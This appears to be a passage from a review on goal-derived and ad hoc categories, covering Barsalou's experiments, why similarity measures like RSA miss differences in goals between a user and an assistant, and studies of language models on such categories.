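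A user model with one fixed set of weights, like the personalized DreamSim models, would average a user's weights across contexts. If a user's weight for work is 4 half the time and 1 the other half, the model would use 2.5. The drinks are the odd one out only when the weight is above 3, so the model would always pick the meeting and be wrong whenever the user was thinking about calls.

Learning separate weights for every context would take many more answers. With the 66 THINGS dimensions, five contexts would require 330 weights per person instead of 66. It might be more practical to learn from many people how a context usually changes the weights, as Born and colleagues did, and use each user's answers only to adjust for where that user differs from the usual pattern.

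## Goal-derived categories and what similarity tests miss

Context can change how alike two things seem, and a goal can group things that hardly anyone would call similar. Children, jewelry and a pet have little in common, but all are things to save from a burning house. This is a goal-derived category, one whose members belong together because they serve a goal. An ad hoc category is a goal-derived category that someone makes up for the occasion and has not yet established in memory. Foods to eat on a diet may be an ad hoc category for someone starting a first diet, but not for someone who has dieted for years.

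*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) compared ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire, with common ones, such as birds and fruit. Common categories follow the way features occur together in the world. For example, an animal with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to have gills. Ad hoc categories cut across these patterns. People might carry a dog, a stereo and a blanket out of a fire, but the dog has more in common with a cow, which few people keep at home.

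### How well people remember ad hoc categories

In one experiment, Barsalou gave 24 students sets of four things and asked them to name a category that included all four. One set was getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school. Half the students first read a short story about someone with a relevant goal. For this set, the story was about a man who had moved to California over a year earlier and still had no good friends there. The students rated how easy it was to find each category, with 7 as the easiest.

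| Set | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Common category | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Ad hoc category | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Unrelated things | 2.0 | 1.3 |

For each ad hoc set, the 12 students without a story came up with almost six different categories on average, compared with just over two for the 12 who had read the story. The story made no such difference for common categories, because items such as an apple and a peach bring fruit to mind without it.

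Ad hoc categories are also harder to recall. Barsalou had 36 students learn 48 words in 12 groups of four. Some students got common categories, others got ad hoc ones, such as things that can fall on your head, and the rest got groups of unrelated words.

| | Common | Ad hoc | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| Groups with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 9.4 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
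| Words recalled from each of those groups (of 4) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

An ad hoc category helped students recall the rest of a group of words once they had recalled one of them. But it did not help them recall that first word, since they remembered no more ad hoc groups than groups of unrelated words.

When 20 other students each named four members of a category, their 80 answers included about 20 different members for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one. On average, 84% of students gave the most popular answer for a common category and 56% for an ad hoc category. Some of this difference could be because the ad hoc categories have more members. Barsalou thinks familiarity matters too, because the common categories had an average of 1.2 members that at least 16 of the 20 students named, while the ad hoc categories had none.

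Barsalou suggests that if people have no list of an ad hoc category's members in memory, they search a familiar category and test what they find. Someone looking for a restaurant with a view of the sunset might go through the local Indian and seafood restaurants, checking each for large windows that face west.

Repeated use makes these categories more like common ones. In unfinished work that Barsalou describes, students could not at first estimate how many members of each ad hoc category they had just seen, although people do this well for common categories. After a week of using the ad hoc categories repeatedly, students estimated equally well for both kinds. A user who travels every month may therefore have a settled idea of what to pack, which an assistant could learn from past trips, while someone packing for a first expedition may still be deciding.

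### Typical and untypical members

Some members of a common category are better examples of it than others. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Barsalou found equally clear differences in ad hoc categories. Twelve students rated how typical six members of each category were, and another 12 ranked them.

| | Common | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students' ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |
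| Agreement between students' rankings | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Spread of the average ratings (standard deviation) | 1.44 | 1.65 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The agreement figures estimate how closely one student's answers match another's, so they don't depend on the number of students.

In an earlier experiment, which also included things outside the category, agreement on the rankings was much higher, at 0.87, but only 0.54 among the clear members and 0.37 among the clear non-members. As in Hampton and Passanisi's study, easy items made people seem to agree more than they did about the rest. Barsalou also included eight borderline items, such as moving from Las Vegas to Reno to escape the Mafia, and the students were divided over five.

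Even strictly defined categories, such as things that float, had typical members. A sailboat spends more time floating than a basketball does, and Barsalou suggests that such differences may affect people's ratings. The study covered only a few ad hoc categories, so it doesn't show that all of them have typical members.

### What makes a member typical

In common categories, typical members tend to resemble the other members. A robin has more in common with most birds than a penguin does. Barsalou compared this explanation of typicality with two others in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985).

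One influence on how typical something seems of a goal-derived category is its closeness to an ideal, the feature that would best serve the goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal might be zero calories, even though almost all foods have some. Another influence is frequency of instantiation, or how often something serves as a member of the category. A salad may be a typical diet food because dieters eat salads so often, even if the dressing is high in calories.

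Resemblance to other members was the main predictor of typicality in common categories. In goal-derived categories, typicality depended on ideals and frequency, and resemblance did not predict it once Barsalou accounted for those two. Ideals also matter in some common categories. For example, people find a vegetable more typical if it is nutritious, as well as if it resembles other vegetables. General familiarity did not predict typicality in either kind of category. A second experiment showed that resemblance and ideals can each cause differences in typicality, and that what determines typicality in a given category can change with context.

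Barsalou's explanation is that the concept behind a goal-derived category contains only the properties that matter for the goal. When someone judges things not to eat on a diet, calories count and everything else about the food has a weight of zero. We can write this with a formula much like INDSCAL's:

distance from the ideal = √[Σ w_t (x_t − ideal_t)²]

Here x_t is the item's position on dimension t, and w_t is the dimension's weight for the goal. The smaller the distance, the more typical the item. This formula compares an item with an ideal, rather than with another item as INDSCAL does. So if a person judges similarity with the goal in mind, their judgments can reveal their weights but not their ideal.

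### Two systems that RSA can't tell apart

Suppose a user and an assistant rate how different six of the user's possessions are from one another, with no goal in mind. Both rate any two things of the same kind as 2 apart and any other two as 8 apart. Their dissimilarity matrices are identical, so RSA gives the highest possible score, 1. Then both must choose three of the six to save from a fire. The user saves whatever would be hardest to replace, and the assistant saves whatever costs the most.

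| Possession | Kind | Hard to replace | Price | User saves it | Assistant saves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Animal | 10 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Goldfish | Animal | 4 | 0 | No | No |
| Grandmother's ring | Jewelry | 9 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Gold bracelet | Jewelry | 1 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Photo album | Book | 8 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Rare atlas | Book | 3 | 8 | No | Yes |

The user and the assistant agree about only two of the six items, the ring and the goldfish. The assistant leaves the cat behind and rescues the atlas. Asking more general similarity questions would not reveal the problem, because neither replacement nor price affects how the user or the assistant compares a cat with an atlas in general.

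Asking the user and the assistant to repeat the similarity task with the fire in mind would help. If the user then compares things by how hard they are to replace and the assistant by price, the rank correlation between their similarity matrices falls from 1 to 0.10.

Similarity judgments can miss a difference in goals even when each person's goal is stated. Suppose one person wants to lose weight and another wants to gain it, and both choose foods by calories. A salad has 150 calories, a sandwich 450 and a burger 900. For both people, the salad and the sandwich are 300 calories apart, the sandwich and the burger 450, and the salad and the burger 750. Their similarity matrices are therefore identical, although the salad is the best choice for one and the worst for the other. The adjusted Rand index can also miss this difference, because it compares which foods are grouped together but not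 which group each person would eat. To detect it, researchers have to ask which foods belong in the category of foods to eat on each diet, or how good an example each food is.

### Tests of language models and memory search

Ad hoc categories seem like a hard test for a system that learns only from text, because people form them to act in the world. In *Getting Situated*, Edinger and Goldstone (2022) gave several language models categorization tasks that people had also done. Some of the prompts, such as things that children often lose, came from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions.

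According to a summary in *Lexical Search Dynamics in Taxonomic, Thematic, and Ad hoc Categories* (Hambric, Jones and Kumar, 2025), only one of 20 answers to these prompts was correct. BERT came closest to people's answers, which Edinger and Goldstone attributed to its ability to use the context of a word. They were more positive than the summary, concluding that language models may partly capture the properties that matter in a situation.

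Barsalou found that people also give more varied answers for ad hoc categories than for common ones, so a model could give a sensible answer that few people gave. To judge the score of one in 20, we would need to know how often one person's answers match other people's.

Hambric and colleagues tested models of how people search their memory. Participants had one minute to type as many members of a category as they could, and between 501 and 616 people gave usable lists for each of six categories. The models treat this search like an animal's search for food. A person names several similar things, such as African animals, then moves on to another group after running out of answers in the first. The models predict each new answer from how common the word is and how similar it is to the previous answer, and some also use how similar the two words sound.

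The table shows how much the best model for each category improved on a random one, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion. Higher numbers mean a larger improvement.

| Category | What connects the members | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Shared features | 69.7 |
| Occupations | Shared features | 32.2 |
| Things in a classroom | Shared setting | 18.5 |
| Things at the beach | Shared setting | 16.1 |
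| Things to rescue from a burning home | Shared goal | 9.2 |
| Excuses for being late | Shared goal | 3.0 |

Part of the drop is probably due to shorter lists. People named about seven fewer things on average in the ad hoc categories than in animals and occupations, and the measure sums the model's success over all the answers, so shorter lists tend to score lower.

Hambric and colleagues blame the similarity scores the models used, which came from a 2018 sentence-embedding program. The program gave "snow storm" and "ice storm" a score of 0.64, but "slept in" and "forgot to set alarm" only 0.24, although the second pair is also closely related as excuses for being late. Because the program gave each pair the same score whatever the purpose, this result is only weak evidence of what a language model could do if given the goal.

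Another approach is to read particular features from the embeddings. In semantic projection, a researcher draws a line through the embedding space from one word to its opposite, such as from "small" to "large", and measures how far along it each item lies:

position = item · (large − small) / length of (large − small)

The dot is the inner product. If "small" is (1, 2) and "large" is (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), with length 5. A mouse at (1, 1) has position 7/5 = 1.4, and an elephant at (5, 5) has position 7. For a category such as "zoo animals you can bring on a plane", a model could combine only the positions for size and danger.

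That category comes from Dracheva, Jiang and Anderson's *Predicting Ad Hoc Categories with Word Embeddings* (2025). They planned to ask people for members of new categories, then compare the embeddings with people's ratings of features to find which dimensions best predict the answers. Their poster abstract gives no results. A system that uses projection also has to identify which features serve the goal, and Barsalou thought this was perhaps one of the hardest problems in explaining ad hoc categories.

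### Concepts that a model works out from a description

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, 2025) found more flexibility in language models. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 example descriptions paired with the words they define, then a new description without its word. Given "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should answer "moon". For objects from THINGS, it gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

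The model did more than copy from the examples. When Xu and colleagues included the new description among the examples, paired with a meaningless label, the model at first repeated that label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

They then used the model's internal representations of these concepts to predict people's ratings of particular features, such as how fast animals are. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.82. The same representations matched 52.4% of the THINGS odd-one-out choices, well below the ceiling of about 68%. The two scores are on different scales, but they suggest that a model's representations can capture a great deal about the features of things even if its overall similarities are a mediocre match for people's.

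A model that can rank animals by size and danger has most of what it needs for a goal-derived category such as animals to take on a plane. However, Xu and colleagues named the feature each time and did not test goals. To choose things to save from a fire, a model must also work out that it matters whether something is expensive or hard to replace, and that color doesn't matter.

The language models in these studies are all far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 3 from 2024. The newer models would probably have little trouble naming sensible things to save from a fire, but we can't tell from these studies how well they would do or whether their choices would suit a particular user.

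### Failures of the test and failures of the model

If an assistant agrees with a user's similarity judgments but saves the wrong things, the problem may be with the test or with the assistant. Researchers could find out which by giving the assistant more information in steps and checking its choices after each step.

| What the assistant knows | If its choices now match the user's |
|---|---|
| The goal | The similarity test was at fault, because it left out the goal |
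| The goal and the user's ideal | The assistant lacked information about the user |
| The goal, the ideal and facts about each possession | The assistant lacked facts, such as whose ring it was |

If its choices are still wrong after the last step, the assistant can't apply the ideal to the items it is given, and it needs better reasoning or a better representation. The assistant in the fire example would probably succeed at the second step, because it only has to replace one feature with another.

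By this standard, the memory search results were poor mainly because Hambric and colleagues used similarities that did not take the goal into account. Edinger and Goldstone gave their models the category, so the wrong answers are better evidence of a failure in the models, at least those of 2022.

### The same goal with different ideals

Even an assistant that knows the goal may apply the wrong ideal. Suppose two users ask an assistant to hold their calls "when it's a bad time". One wants to avoid being rude, so a colleague's wedding is an excellent example of a bad time and an online lecture, with the user's microphone off, is a poor one. The other wants to avoid missing anything important, so the lecture is a better example than the wedding. Both would want their calls held during a board meeting, so an assistant that had seen only board meetings could not tell which user it was working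 for.

Barsalou's results allow for large differences of this kind. The agreement between students' ratings was 0.56, so even a perfect model of what they share would correlate at only about √0.56, or 0.75, with one student's ratings. The students rated each item only once, so the remaining variation could come from different ideals, different experience of the category members or careless answers.

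A test for an individual user could work like this:

1. The researcher states a goal, and the user says which items belong in the category and how good an example each one is. The set includes items on which likely ideals disagree, such as the wedding and the lecture.
2. The user does the same for a second goal with the same items.
3. The assistant predicts the user's answers for new items under both goals.
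4. The user rates some of the items again a few weeks later.

The second goal can show whether the assistant responds to goals at all. For example, a user might rate a photo album 9 as something to save from a fire and 1 as something to sell at a garage sale, and rate an old lamp 2 and 8 for the same goals. The ratings change by −8 for the album and +6 for the lamp, but an assistant that ignores the goal predicts no change for either. Correlating the predicted changes with the real ones would show how well the assistant predicts the effect of switching goals, without giving it credit for knowing which things the user rates highly in general.

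But most people would save a photo album and sell a lamp, so the predictions should also fit this user better than they fit other users, as with category sorting. They should get worse if the assistant receives another person's stated ideal instead.

### Agreements that extend to new things

Testing on new items matters because a user can't discuss everything with an assistant in advance. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an agreement between two people extends to things they haven't discussed. The experiment analyzed 151 pairs of people and used tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, which people can describe in many ways.

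Each person first described 20 tangrams alone, then played a game with a partner using ten other tangrams. Over five rounds, the partners took turns describing a figure for the other to pick out. Five of the figures were targets in every round, and the other five were targets only once. The partners became faster and more accurate with the repeated figures and settled on shorter descriptions of them. Finally, each person described the original 20 tangrams again.

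The experiment used groups of three similar figures, for example three that looked like a person walking. The partners discussed one figure from each group during the game and described the other two before and after the game. Ji and colleagues used the cosine similarity of text embeddings to measure how similar the partners' descriptions of these undiscussed figures were. The similarity was about 0.03 higher after the game than before.

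This is a small change on a scale where identical descriptions score 1, and some of it could come from practice at describing tangrams. If the agreements themselves caused it, the rise should be larger for figures similar to the repeated ones. Ji and colleagues found a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. They interpret their Bayes factor of 15.5 as strong evidence for the difference, but it matches the odds implied by their 94% probability for the effect, so it seems to concern the direction of the difference more than its size.

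The descriptions people used in the game also carried over more to figures that looked more like the ones they had discussed, and the effect fell off faster than linearly as the figures became less similar. Generalizing by similarity would be useful to an assistant when similar things call for similar treatment. If a user and an assistant agree to hold calls during one board meeting, the agreement will probably suit the next one.

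Goal-derived categories are harder because their members may look nothing alike. Suppose the user tells the assistant to save the photo album. An assistant that generalizes by overall similarity might add the rare atlas, because it is also a book, but not the cat. If the assistant asks why the album matters and learns that the user couldn't replace it, the assistant has a reason to save the cat and leave the atlas.
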